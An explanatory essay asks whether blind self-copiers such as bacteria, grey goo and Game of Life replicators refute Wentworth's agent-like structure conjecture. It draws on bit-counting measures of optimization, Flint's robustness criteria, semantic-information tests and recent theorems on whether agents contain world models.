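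One of Wentworth's readers raised a similar case from AI. Somebody sends a few lines of code to a remote server, starting a superintelligence that goes on to optimize every part of the world. The reader said that this counts as a fairly small amount of optimization by Wentworth's measure, because the chance of typing those lines at random isn't that small. Three lines of 40 characters, each chosen from 64 possible keys, would come to 720 bits. In practice nobody would type them by luck, but 720 bits is very little compared with the changes that would follow.

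Wentworth accepted this but replied that such a short message doesn't let the sender pick a specific goal for the superintelligence, because that would take more bits. The sender cannot steer the world to a particular target unless the world was already likely to reach it or the message contains enough bits to select it. The same applies to someone who opens a vial of self-replicating machines. The effects may be worldwide, but the person can choose only among the few results the available vials would produce.

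A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an even simpler example. One button produces the best possible world by your standards, and the other produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet Yudkowsky's measure assigns vastly more optimization to the first press. The commenter concluded that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. If the baseline is instead a choice between the two buttons, each press counts as one bit.

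Randomizing the seed still requires choosing a baseline. Another of Wentworth's readers imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. An hour of play contains 36 million bits of input, so a player can't cause anything that random inputs would produce with a probability below 2^(−36,000,000). But a player who walks away from a real game gives no input. With that as the baseline, any other series of inputs has a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no useful limit. For the dish, the baseline might be random molecules, random DNA in a working cell or another strain from the freezer. The limit is nine million bits with random DNA and ten with another strain.

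A system that observes its surroundings can do more with a fixed number of output bits. *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* gives an example in which a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. Someone who has to guess the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of getting through, so on average they can use about a billionth of a bit. Seeing the password first lets them use all million bits, so 50 bits of observation can add far more than 50 bits of control.

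This doesn't contradict the limit set by the seed, because a system that reacts to observations needs rules for doing so. If it observes *o* bits and produces *a* bits of action, a complete table of its responses contains *a* × 2^*o* bits. With ten bits of observation and one bit of action, the table has 1,024 bits. The seed has to contain this table or a shorter set of rules that produces the same responses. A perfectly blind copier has only one response, so it can't use a password even if the password is written on the feedstock.

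### Does the answer depend on the variables?

A commenter on Flint's essay about optimization argued that his definition can make almost any system look powerful. You can add any number of dummy variables to a system's description and stipulate that each resets to zero at every step. This makes the basin of attraction as large as you like while the target region stays the same size. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but thought the answer would still depend on somebody's prior assumptions.

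The objection works against the first baseline. Adding a million dummy bits to the toy world makes the final arrangement 2^1,000,000 times rarer, so the replicator's count rises by a million bits even though it does nothing more. The count against the second baseline stays the same, because the dummy variables reset to zero whether the seed's site contains s or a random pattern, and so contribute no divergence. Small differences in temperature across the broth are a real example. They even out with or without bacteria, so recording them adds to the first count and hardly at all to the second.

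Leaving variables out cannot raise the divergence, because the data-processing inequality also applies to simplifying a description. For example, suppose that 1,024 of the possible patterns make working replicators. If you record only whether each site contains one of them, and not which one, the first count falls by ten bits per site. The second baseline is useful because its result never exceeds b, whatever variables you use to describe the rest of the world. The result can still vary below that limit, and b itself depends on how finely you describe the seed.

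People's preferences can determine which variables to count. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position means getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not the photon, so the entropy of the variables they care about falls even though total entropy doesn't. This method doesn't work for bacteria because they can't tell us what they prefer.

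Another commenter on the 2023 review worried that the measure depends on the observer's knowledge, since someone who fully understands a process will never find its outcome improbable. Someone replied that the measure is how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer. Even if you are certain that the seed is *E. coli*, you can still calculate what a random seed would have done.

### Can anyone name the target afterwards?

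*Defining optimization* compares the problem of targets chosen after the event to the fact that, for any series of choices, someone can construct a utility function that those choices maximize. It says that this is not a serious challenge, but that a good definition should deal with it.

In Yudkowsky's view, talk of optimization is worthwhile only if stating the goal and the power of the process makes the whole description shorter. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, anyone can claim that some mind wanted exactly that string, which had a probability of 2^(−30). But stating that target takes 30 bits, as many as the claim explains. If the flips all land heads, the target "all heads" takes only a few bits to state and would explain nearly 30.

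The replicator easily passes this test when the baseline is complete disorder. Describing the target takes b bits for the pattern plus a short instruction that it should be everywhere, while the outcome counts as bN bits of optimization for N copies. With 20 billion copies, the length of the description is negligible by comparison. You could therefore detect the regularity in a full dish without knowing in advance which bacterium to expect.

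It fails if only the seed is randomized, because the outcome is then worth at most b bits and writing out the pattern already uses b. The same is true of the 30 coin flips. A row of ten heads is worth only one bit if the first coin is fair and the other nine copy it.

Real replicators do somewhat better than the coins because few patterns can copy themselves. The description "the dish is full of something that copies itself" is short and can be written before seeing the outcome. If v of the 2^b possible patterns would achieve this, the outcome is worth b − log₂ v bits. For bacteria, the number of bits is probably large, since most random strings of DNA would not replicate. But the seed could already copy itself before it entered the dish, so its growth added none of these bits.

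## Does a replicator still reach its end state when something opposes it?

A population of identical copies can lose nearly all its members and soon replace them, but anything that destroys one copy is likely to destroy the rest too. This matters for the agent-like structure conjecture, which applies only to systems that steer robustly. The people who discussed the conjecture in 2022 did not settle how much opposition a system must overcome to count as robust.

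### The ball, the robot and the tree

Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimization mainly by how a process responds to disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the outcome is. Under Flint's definition, a system must move from its basin of attraction to a smaller target region and keep heading there when disturbed. A reviewer pointed out that the second requirement is redundant, since a system pushed to another point in its basin will reach the target anyway. So whether a system still reaches its target depends on whether the disturbance leaves it inside its basin.

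Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system. If you move one of them a few inches, they all come to rest in different places. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many ways, and how severely, you can disturb the system without changing where it ends up. A self-driving car can recover if you move it to another part of the road, but not if you scramble critical code in its computer. Duality is how clearly you can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase has high duality. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target that it reaches just as reliably.

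A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from any position and at any moderate speed, but a barrier across the slope will stop it, and so will turning the ball into a cube. No microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. The system also has new weaknesses, since one flipped bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot, and a similarly small change could reverse its goal, so that it carried the ball to the highest point.

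Flint's tree grows in a sealed plot 100 metres on each side. The basin includes every arrangement of the plot's atoms that contains a viable tree, even if only a seed, and the targets are the arrangements in which the tree is as large as it can grow. If you cut the tree off at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. He sees no separate engine in the tree. DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damaging the DNA in a few cells barely affects the tree's growth. To change the shape of the leaves, however, you would have to edit the DNA in all the cells at once.

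For the bacterial dish, the configuration space is every possible arrangement of the atoms in the broth and cells. The basin contains the arrangements with at least one live cell, enough food and nothing that kills the cells. The target region contains the arrangements with as many live cells as the food supports, though the dish stays there only until the cells starve.

Duality falls as the population grows. At first the single cell is easy to tell from the broth, and destroying it ends the process. Ten hours later there are about a billion cells, all made from the broth, and killing any million of them would make almost no difference.

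### Removing 99% of the copies

If you remove a fraction f of the copies, the population needs log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings to regain its previous size. For 99%, that is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 doublings. With plenty of food and a doubling time of 20 minutes, the delays for *E. coli* are:

| Cells removed | Doublings needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
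| 99.9999% | 19.9 | 6 hours 39 minutes |
| All but one in a billion | 29.9 | 10 hours |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the loss, so even enormous losses set the replicator back only briefly. Grey goo that doubled every 100 seconds would make up for a 99% loss in 11 minutes.

Removing cells also removes the food they were made from. Ten hours after the start, the dish holds one sixty-fourth of its final population. Removing 99% of the cells then takes away about 1.5% of the food, so the dish still reaches about 98.5% of its usual maximum. Removing 99% once the dish is full leaves the survivors almost no food to grow on.

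Repeated losses can wipe the population out. Suppose somebody removes 99% of the cells every two hours, starting when there are a billion. The survivors multiply 64-fold between removals, so each removal leaves 64% as many cells as the one before. After about three days, the expected number of survivors is less than one. If the removals come every two and a half hours instead, the survivors multiply 181-fold and the population grows until food runs short. The break-even interval, shown in the table, is 2 hours and 13 minutes.

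The cells do the same thing in both cases. A technician trying to save the culture could notice the schedule and move some cells to another dish.

### Why identical copies share a weakness

A large number of copies protects a population only if their losses are independent. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

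Suppose somebody develops a poison with a 99% chance of working against this design and spreads it to every copy. If the copies and their surroundings are identical, it will work on all of them or none. The chance of losing the whole population is 99%, whether there are a thousand copies or a trillion. A population spread across a continent is safer only because the poison may not reach every copy.

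Flint's robot lifts the ball when the barrier stops it from rolling, but a population of blind copiers has only one way of making copies. When that fails, every copy is stuck in the same way.

Real bacteria are somewhat less limited. An *E. coli* cell can switch to another sugar if its usual one runs out, but only because its genome already includes the instructions. About 3% of the cells in a full dish also differ genetically from the founder, and some of them might survive the poison. Drexler's machine would have only the alternatives its designer put on the tape, unless a copying error happened to produce a useful one.

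### Changing the target before and after the spread

Before growth starts, you can change which strain fills the dish by replacing the founding cell with one from another strain.

After four hours there are 4,096 cells. If you replace one of them with a cell of another strain that grows equally fast, its descendants will make up 1/4,096 of the full dish, or about 17 million of its 69 billion cells. Replacing the single cell at the start would fill the whole dish with the other strain. After twelve hours, you would have to replace all 69 billion cells to get the same result.

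You could also introduce a faster strain and let it take over. Suppose it doubles 1.1 times for every doubling of the old strain. The ratio of new cells to old then doubles once every ten doublings of the old strain. Starting from one cell in 69 billion, the ratio has to double 36 times for the new strain to draw level. That takes 360 doublings of the old strain, or five days at 20 minutes each. Someone would have to keep supplying fresh broth and removing surplus cells throughout.

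In all these cases the new target is still a dish full of something that copies itself. Flint's robot, by contrast, can take the ball to any place entered into its memory, without any change to the machinery that moves it.

### What kind of opposition should count?

In the comments under Wentworth's post, Flint suggested that a pathogen released into a large human population might steer everyone towards coughing. The virus is not a consequentialist, meaning it does not choose actions for their expected results. Coughing is a very loose target, since a person who coughs can be almost anywhere and doing almost anything. The virus particles are a better example of a small target region because they vary less than the people they infect, just as marbled crayfish vary less than the lakes they live in.

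Adam Jermyn replied that a pathogen that doesn't evolve can't steer the world robustly, because immune systems adapt to it and people develop vaccines. Like the poison in the calculation above, a vaccine can work against every copy with the same structure. Jermyn made a similar point about another of Flint's examples, a computer programmed to take over other machines through an unknown flaw in Linux. The computer succeeds only until somebody fixes the flaw, whereas an agent with a world model and a planner could look for other flaws.

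His two suggestions about the bomb are harder to apply to replicators. The first was that brute force shouldn't count. He compared the bomb to humans, who can easily overcome a small number of ants. But all steering needs some energy, and another commenter, tailcalled, thought that optimization might only be possible when a system has enough energy to control the level below. Using a great deal of force also doesn't rule out planning, since a demolition crew does both. Even if people agreed on an energy limit, a replicator could probably stay within it. Filling the dish with bacteria releases at most about 150 joules of heat, roughly enough energy to lift a 15-kilogram suitcase by one metre.

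Jermyn's other suggestion, to require that a system's actions fit the starting situation, is easier to test from outside, because you can put the system in several situations and compare what it does. The bomb fails this test, Drexler's machine mostly fails and a bacterium partly passes. The wall-following maze robot passes easily, even though it has no map. The condition therefore excludes the bomb without guaranteeing that everything left has a world model. This makes it look principled, because a condition chosen only to save the conjecture would also have excluded the maze robot.

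Thane Ruthenis asked for much more. He wanted the system to steer against powerful opposition, or at least to be able to find strategies against arbitrarily complex opposition. His example was a thermostat that keeps a room at a set temperature while a hostile human civilization tries to cool it. Bacteria clearly fail this test, but a person with a heater would fail it too. Requiring that a system be able to find strategies also comes close to requiring a planner, which is part of what the conjecture is supposed to prove.

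Ruthenis thought the word "robustly" could probably cover all this, but Wentworth gave it a weaker meaning, which would rule out supposed counterexamples that work only under very specific conditions. A replicator that fills any dish of broth and survives the loss of 99% of its copies arguably meets that standard, even though it has no defense against a new poison.

Ruthenis also said that the system and its target must be fully exposed to the world. If something shielded them from most outside influences, simple rules would be enough to handle the rest. A covered dish is a mild example of such shielding, since the lid keeps out competing microbes. The condition seems reasonable because it follows from his explanation of why a world model would be necessary. It also makes marbled crayfish spreading across an island a fairer test than bacteria in a covered dish.

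Requiring success against every possible opponent would be much harder to justify. Human agents can't meet that standard, and defenders of the conjecture could reject any counterexample by imagining a stronger opponent. In a fairer test, replicators and recognised agents would both face the same kinds of opposition, specified in advance.

### Does a black hole pass?

A commenter named Shmi proposed the black hole under Wentworth's post. Its enormous entropy seems to rule it out, but that depends on which variables you choose. An outside observer can describe a settled black hole by just its mass, spin and electric charge, and in those three variables, very different collections of matter end up in what looks like a tiny target region.

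Requiring robustness excludes the black hole more convincingly, because a black hole doesn't reliably draw in distant objects. It is extremely robust in one respect, since throwing matter into it only makes it heavier. But the stars in our galaxy orbit the centre, where there is a large black hole, and most of them are not falling in. If the Sun became a black hole of the same mass, the Earth would stay in its orbit. A spacecraft outside the point of no return can escape with a powerful enough engine, and the black hole's pull doesn't increase in response.

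A black hole fails to steer distant matter even when the only opposition is some sideways motion, so its basin contains mainly matter that is already close or heading almost straight towards it. This objection doesn't depend on Jermyn's conditions or on demanding success against arbitrary opponents. A replicator does better on the same test. If you divide a dish of swimming bacteria with a wall that has a small gap, some will get through by chance and fill the other side.

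### Robustness in the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life is a convenient place to make these ideas exact. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. People have built working computers inside the grid using only these rules.

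Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, call the starting state of the rest of the grid a context. They define robustness as follows:

A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if the grid eventually has property P no matter which context in C you place p in.

A pattern seems more like an optimizing system as C gets larger and P gets more restrictive. The context can also include future disturbances, such as a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) on course to hit p after 500 steps. With this definition, anyone who claims that a pattern is robust has to say what it is robust against.

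Some of their examples correspond to Flint's. A block, a square of four cells that are on, resembles the bottle cap because it stays in place. A pattern called an eater resembles the ball in the valley because it can absorb gliders arriving along a particular path and return to its original shape. They also imagine a mobile eater that would look for patterns to consume, which resembles the ball with its robot.

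A glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, is retargetable because you can rotate it to fire into any quarter of the grid. A computer built inside the grid has as many targets as it has possible outputs, and you choose one by changing the input. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. If a small change can give it a new target, something in its surroundings may make that change. The bacteria in the dish seem to go from retargetable to robust as they multiply. The founder is easy to replace or kill, whereas the grown population can survive enormous losses but is very hard to redirect.

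### Can a small corner control the whole grid?

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asked whether a small pattern could determine the state of an enormous grid. In his example, the grid is 10^30 by 10^30 cells, and you may arrange a corner of 10^20 by 10^20 cells, which is one part in 10^20 of the grid. The other cells start at random, and you can't look at them first. After a huge number of steps, the whole grid has to resemble a smiley face.

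No pattern can succeed against every possible starting state. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, with everything else switched off. The grid would then stay symmetrical forever, so it could never form an upright face. Flint therefore required success for only 99% of starting states, since most contain no such copy.

He proposed the AI hypothesis, that any pattern able to control a region much larger than itself does so through recognisably AI-like perception, cognition and action. To exclude an exploding star, he required that the pattern be able to produce any given simple shape. This rules out explosions without appealing to entropy, because they can't be directed to produce a different shape. It also rules out a replicator that can only fill the grid with copies of itself, but not one whose instructions include a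 picture and a way to track its position.

It is not entirely clear whether replicators such as bacteria count as AI-like under the hypothesis. In the comments, Flint said he saw no fundamental difference between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs, because they all start small and reshape large regions. Richard Ngo objected that some of these are intelligent and some aren't. Flint said he had almost called the idea "the life hypothesis". If a bacterium counts as AI-like, the hypothesis could be true even if controlling a large region doesn't require a world model.

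### When a Life replicator meets debris

Oscar Cunningham, who follows the work of Life hobbyists, explained that the random part of the grid would soon settle into what they call ash, a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. The ash is a passive obstacle, and intelligent rivals would almost certainly not form there by chance. A particular pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2^n chance of appearing at any given place, so a random grid of area A should contain it if n is less than about log₂ A. A grid of 10^60 cells should therefore contain any pattern up to about 14 cells square, which is probably far too small to do anything clever.

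Even so, it is a serious problem for Life replicators. Hobbyists have built patterns that copy themselves, such as one Dave Greene completed in 2013, but these run on an otherwise empty grid. In a comment on Krakovna and Kumar's post, Cunningham wrote that changing anything in a Life pattern typically causes an explosion that destroys the whole pattern and leaves more ash. Nobody knows whether any pattern can recover from a change to any one of its cells. A replicator designed for empty space would therefore probably blow up when it hit its first piece of debris, whereas a bacterium can survive bumping into a grain of sand.

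Cunningham tried to clear a path through the ash by slowly firing gliders into it along twenty adjacent lanes. He hoped each collision would destroy more ash than it created, but the debris built up instead. Another commenter, JenniferRM, reported the same "stalagmite of ash" from a similar experiment with glider guns. Greene later wrote that hobbyists had made significant progress by October 2021. He thought an ash-clearing machine now looked much more likely. Such a machine might let a very slow pattern draw the smiley face with a success rate above 99%, he thought, but nobody had fully proven the method.

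Cunningham also sketched a replicator that could survive in ash. Each copy would clear the space around it, build new copies there and put up walls of ash between itself and them. If one copy hit something it couldn't handle, it would explode, ideally destroying the obstacle, and the copies behind it would build a replacement. Individual copies wouldn't have to be reliable as long as the population kept growing.

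A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each copy tries to build one new copy on each of its four sides, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. On average, a copy then has 1.2 successors, so the population tends to grow. The chance x that a single founder's line eventually dies out satisfies

x = (0.7 + 0.3x)⁴,

which gives about 60%. With nine separate founders, the chance that all their lines die out is about 1%, which is close to Flint's standard. This leaves out crowding, which would raise the success rate that each copy needs.

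The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. The ash consists of a few common patterns, repeated many times. If one of these always makes a copy explode and survives the explosion, every copy that meets it will fail, and extra founders won't help. The designer has to find a way to handle each common pattern before the replicator starts.

A commenter named itaibn0 doubted the AI hypothesis because the ash is much the same everywhere, so a single strategy should work across the whole grid. Finding that strategy might take great intelligence, but the designer could then hard-code it into the pattern, which would need very little intelligence itself. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, likewise imagined "a bundle of programmed responses" to the different kinds of debris. Cunningham replied that even detecting debris is difficult in Life, because a probe that hits something unexpected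 creates more debris to clean up.

Flint replied to itaibn0 that matter is also spread fairly evenly through our universe, yet rearranging it on a cosmic scale would still seem to require something like an AI. In itaibn0's view, this evenness holds only at the largest scales. At smaller scales the universe contains planets, raindrops and many other structures, and intelligence is valuable for dealing with that variety. On this view, a blind replicator can be robust in uniform surroundings, such as a dish of broth, but needs more built-in responses as its surroundings become more varied.

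Physical replicators also face a constraint that Life lacks. Many states of the Life grid can lead to the same later state, so a machine could in principle erase debris completely. Paul Christiano pointed out that the reversible laws of our physics would make the task impossible for an average starting state. A pattern could succeed only if its surroundings had some helpful feature, such as being mostly empty. For bacteria, that feature is the free energy in the broth.

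## Does a replicator carry a model of the world, or did its maker?

Some of the replicators people imagined for the Life grid would carry a prepared response to every common kind of debris. Somebody would have to work out those responses first, so defenders of the agent-like structure conjecture have two possible replies. They could argue that a successful replicator does contain a model of the world, or that its maker had the model, so the steering began before the replicator existed.

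### Fitting a world and representing it

A key fits a lock because its notches match the lock's pins. A locksmith could work out the lock's shape from the key, so the key contains information about the lock. But no part of the key predicts what the lock will do, and the key works even if nobody examines it.

The genome of *E. coli* has genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, and a biologist who found them could guess that the cell's ancestors lived in mammals. When lactose is present and glucose is scarce, the cell makes the enzymes it needs to digest lactose. This rule pairs a condition with a response, but a world model in Wentworth's sense also has to take in observations and answer queries. A genome barely changes during a cell's life, and reading a gene produces a protein instead of a prediction. The cell can't use its DNA to compare the likely results of swimming left and swimming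 right.

Drexler's machine has even less information to use. Its tape holds instructions for building another machine, which work only if the right molecules are available. A chemist could therefore infer something about the feedstock from the instructions, as a locksmith could infer something about a lock from its key.

### How a bacterium finds sugar

A better candidate for a model is chemotaxis, the mechanism by which *E. coli* swims towards food. Wentworth described it in episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. If you drop a sugar cube into a tray of the bacteria, they soon gather around it. The cell is so small that random noise makes a single measurement of the sugar level unreliable, so it tracks the level over time. It keeps swimming while the level rises, but when the level falls, it stops, tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random direction.

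To do this, the cell needs a record of what the level was a moment ago. Receptors on its surface respond to sugar at once, and a slower process returns their signal to its resting level if the sugar stays constant. (Wentworth spoke of phosphate groups here. In the standard account, the slow part depends on methyl groups, which enzymes attach to the receptors and remove again.) In a simplified version, the cell stores one number, m, which drifts towards the current sugar level c:

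dm/dt = (c − m)/T.

T is the length of the cell's memory, perhaps a few seconds. If the sugar level rises at a steady rate s, m settles at sT below c. With a three-second memory and a level rising by 2 units per second, the gap is 6 units. The cell keeps swimming while c is greater than m and tumbles when c is smaller.

The number m represents something outside the cell, and the cell uses it. It supports a crude forecast, since rising sugar usually means more sugar ahead. But m covers only one substance at one point over a few seconds, and the cell can only use it to decide whether to tumble. If that is enough for a world model, the conjecture's conclusion is very easy to satisfy.

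Biologists often describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions. Wentworth pointed out that the biologists' mathematical models are simple systems of equations with a few feedback loops, and that nobody knows how to translate the equations into goals and world models. He wants to find a translation, but until somebody does, he has no settled way to check his conjecture's conclusion for a bacterium.

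Strains of *E. coli* that can't swim will also fill a flask of well-stirred broth, so m isn't what makes the population fill the dish.

### Scrambling the link with the surroundings

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing. They proposed testing for it by breaking the correlation between the system and its surroundings and seeing how much worse the system does. This test doesn't depend on recognising a model inside the system.

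Suppose a joint probability distribution describes the states of many systems and their environments. Scrambling keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random. You then let both the original and the scrambled pairs run for a time t and compare the results:

value of information = S(scrambled, at t) − S(original, at t).

S is the entropy of the distribution of the systems' states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as their measure of viability because a living system is alive in only a tiny share of its possible arrangements, about one in 2^46,000,000 for *E. coli* by an estimate they cite. If the entropy is high, the system is therefore very unlikely to be alive.

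They give three informal examples. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean will be much the same an hour later, even though it depends on a constant flow of energy. But if birds that have hidden food for the winter are moved to other forests, they can't find their stores, and more of them die. The birds have a lot of valuable information, while the rocks and hurricanes have almost none.

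Not all correlations are useful, so the test also measures the smallest amount of information that preserves full viability. In a worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. But it can eat anything within one step, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the agent needs 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

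A second version of the test leaves the starting pairs alone and scrambles what the system senses while it runs. This version suits a swimming bacterium, which may start with no information about the sugar. If its readings no longer depend on the actual sugar level, it swims at random and finds less food. The value can also be negative, as with a mutant that senses food and swims away from it, which would do better with scrambled readings.

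Both versions give a value of about zero for a blind copier. If a thousand identical copies of Drexler's machine were in a thousand different puddles, swapping them would change nothing. The information that two things share can't exceed the entropy of either, and identical machines have no entropy apart from the stage of copying each has reached. The machine also picks up no readings that would change what it does. A bacterium scores above zero only where food is patchy. In uniform broth it scores about zero too, because there are no differences between places for it to detect.

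How much semantic information a genome carries depends on which genomes it is compared with. Suppose an experiment has two strains that digest different sugars, and each starts in a dish of the sugar it needs. A cell's strain then identifies the sugar in its dish, which is one bit of information. Scrambling the cells between dishes destroys that match, and the half that land in the wrong dish starve. The genomes therefore carry one bit of semantic information in this experiment, but none in an experiment with only one strain. Kolchinsky and Wolpert state that their measures depend on the starting distribution, the timescale and where the researcher draws the boundary of the system.

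A system can score zero and still have a world model. For example, everybody knows that unsupported objects fall, but exchanging people between towns would not reveal this knowledge because it is true everywhere. A positive score doesn't establish a world model either, because the framework deliberately leaves open what internal models a system uses. The definitions also assume a fixed boundary between system and environment, and the paper leaves growing systems for future work. A replicator keeps turning environment into system, so applying the test to one requires either following a single copy or adding a rule for the moving boundary.

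### Why good regulators don't settle it

An older theorem seems to guarantee that anything good at control has a model. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator observes the system's state s and gives a response r, and s and r together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy.

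Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to state s in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B. If A is more common overall, always producing A in that state would lower the entropy. The best regulators therefore produce only one outcome from each state. If several responses would produce it, switching between them achieves nothing, so the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Its response is a function of the system's state:

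r = h(s).

In the theorem, "model" means only this function. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it has such a function, and so does a look-up table. If one response is best in every state, h is a constant, and the regulator counts as a model even though its response contains no information about the system. A blind copier in uniform feedstock could qualify in this way.

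Wentworth gives the theorem "zero credit" as a solution to his problem because it describes only behaviour, and many mechanisms could produce the same function.

In a comment under Wentworth's post, Flint argued that even a system that models and plans might have no separate model to find. The system in his example starts with a rough plan and improves it in small steps. At each step, it samples possible worlds, scores how well each one fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan for all of them, giving more weight to those that fit better. Flint expected this to reach the same plan as a system that first worked out what the world was like, but its memory would never hold an overall picture of the world. A reader later asked whether the sampled worlds were themselves models, and they do seem to be, if only briefly. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version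 of such a system has to keep modelling and planning separate.

### What the newer theorems require

Two recent results from Google DeepMind come closer to what the conjecture needs. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep making good decisions when their surroundings change. A causal model specifies which things affect which others, so it can be used to predict what happens if somebody interferes with one of them.

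The theorem has three main premises. First, the agent's decision must not alter the parts of the world that determine how good the decision was, which is true of predicting the weather but not of building a dam. Second, the best decision must depend on the state of the environment. Third, the agent must do nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes, such as forcing a variable to a value, shifting it by a fixed amount, or randomly mixing such changes. For almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's choices are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The model's errors shrink to zero as the agent's decisions approach the best possible.

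The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose someone wants to carry an umbrella if it rains and leave it at home if it doesn't, and both mistakes are equally bad. The best policy is to take it whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. Now imagine a machine that makes it rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If q is the natural chance of rain, the total chance is p + (1 − p)q. Someone who starts taking the umbrella when p passes 37.5% is acting as if

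0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5,

so q must be 20%. You can learn the natural chance of rain just by watching this person's choices. With more variables, the same method also reveals which of them cause which.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal instead of the surroundings. The agent can affect its environment, which has a finite number of states, and it chooses actions to meet a given goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of success at each.

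The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every such goal. Anyone who can see what the agent does for each goal can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, suppose an action works half the time and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the estimate of how often the action works is off by at most about 10 percentage points. At 5,001 steps, the maximum error is about 1 point. The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making the action work at most k times in a series of attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice shows roughly how often the action would succeed.

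If n is 1, the formula gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues proved that no other method of analyzing the agent's choices would fix this, because those choices may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities even when the agent is perfect at goals that its next action must achieve.

Neither theorem applies to a fixed copier:

| Premise | Theorem | What a fixed copier does |
|---|---|---|
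| Decisions don't alter what determines their success | 2024 | Uses up the feedstock its success depends on |
| Decisions stay good after many kinds of change | 2024 | Does the same thing after every change |
| Every state is reachable from every other | 2025 | Can't turn its copies back into broth |
| The agent observes the full state | 2025 | Observes little or nothing |
| The agent pursues whatever goal it receives | 2025 | Accepts no goals |

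Some of these failures matter less than others, because people also alter their surroundings, can't undo everything they do and never see the full state of the world. The failures in the second and last rows separate the copier from the agents the theorems are meant to describe. A copier that always does the same thing can't do well when different conditions call for different actions. If one action is best in all conditions, the copier may do perfectly, but then the problem doesn't meet the requirement that the best decision depends on the environment. You also can't instruct the bacteria in a dish to fill the left half first and then the right.

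These theorems therefore don't predict that replicators contain models, so replicators don't refute them. In both theorems, the model follows from the variety of conditions or goals that an agent can handle, while Wentworth's premise is about how small and distant the target is. A replicator can hit a small target every time without showing any of that variety. The theorems suggest that a premise about variety might make the conjecture provable.

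Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation. Their theorem does not rule out Brooks's view for systems with a single task. It also falls short of Wentworth's standards. It assumes an environment with no hidden state, which he does not accept, and it shows that an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour, whereas he wants the model to be a separate part of the system.

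*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the first shortcoming by extending the claim to agents that see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds further "selection theorems", Wentworth's term for results about the properties that selection or training tends to produce. Both papers concern general or capable agents, so the theorem still does not apply to the fixed copier.

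### The program and its programmer

The other reply to the counterexample is that the world model was in the process that produced the replicator. One of Flint's naive counterexamples was a computer he had programmed to attack others through a flaw in Linux. The computer has no world model or planner of its own.

Eigil Rischel thought the word "likely" in the conjecture dealt with this. The vast majority of a computer's possible starting states don't contain an unknown flaw and a script for exploiting it. The only way to make such a state likely, he argued, is to include Flint programming the computer, and Flint has a world model. Flint had anticipated this reply for the pathogen, noting that you might say something with goals must have built it.

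In the last reply of the exchange, Flint answered that the same reasoning applies to the programmer. Very few arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms include a person who intends to take over the internet. A script is also much simpler than a human being, so it is more likely to form by chance.

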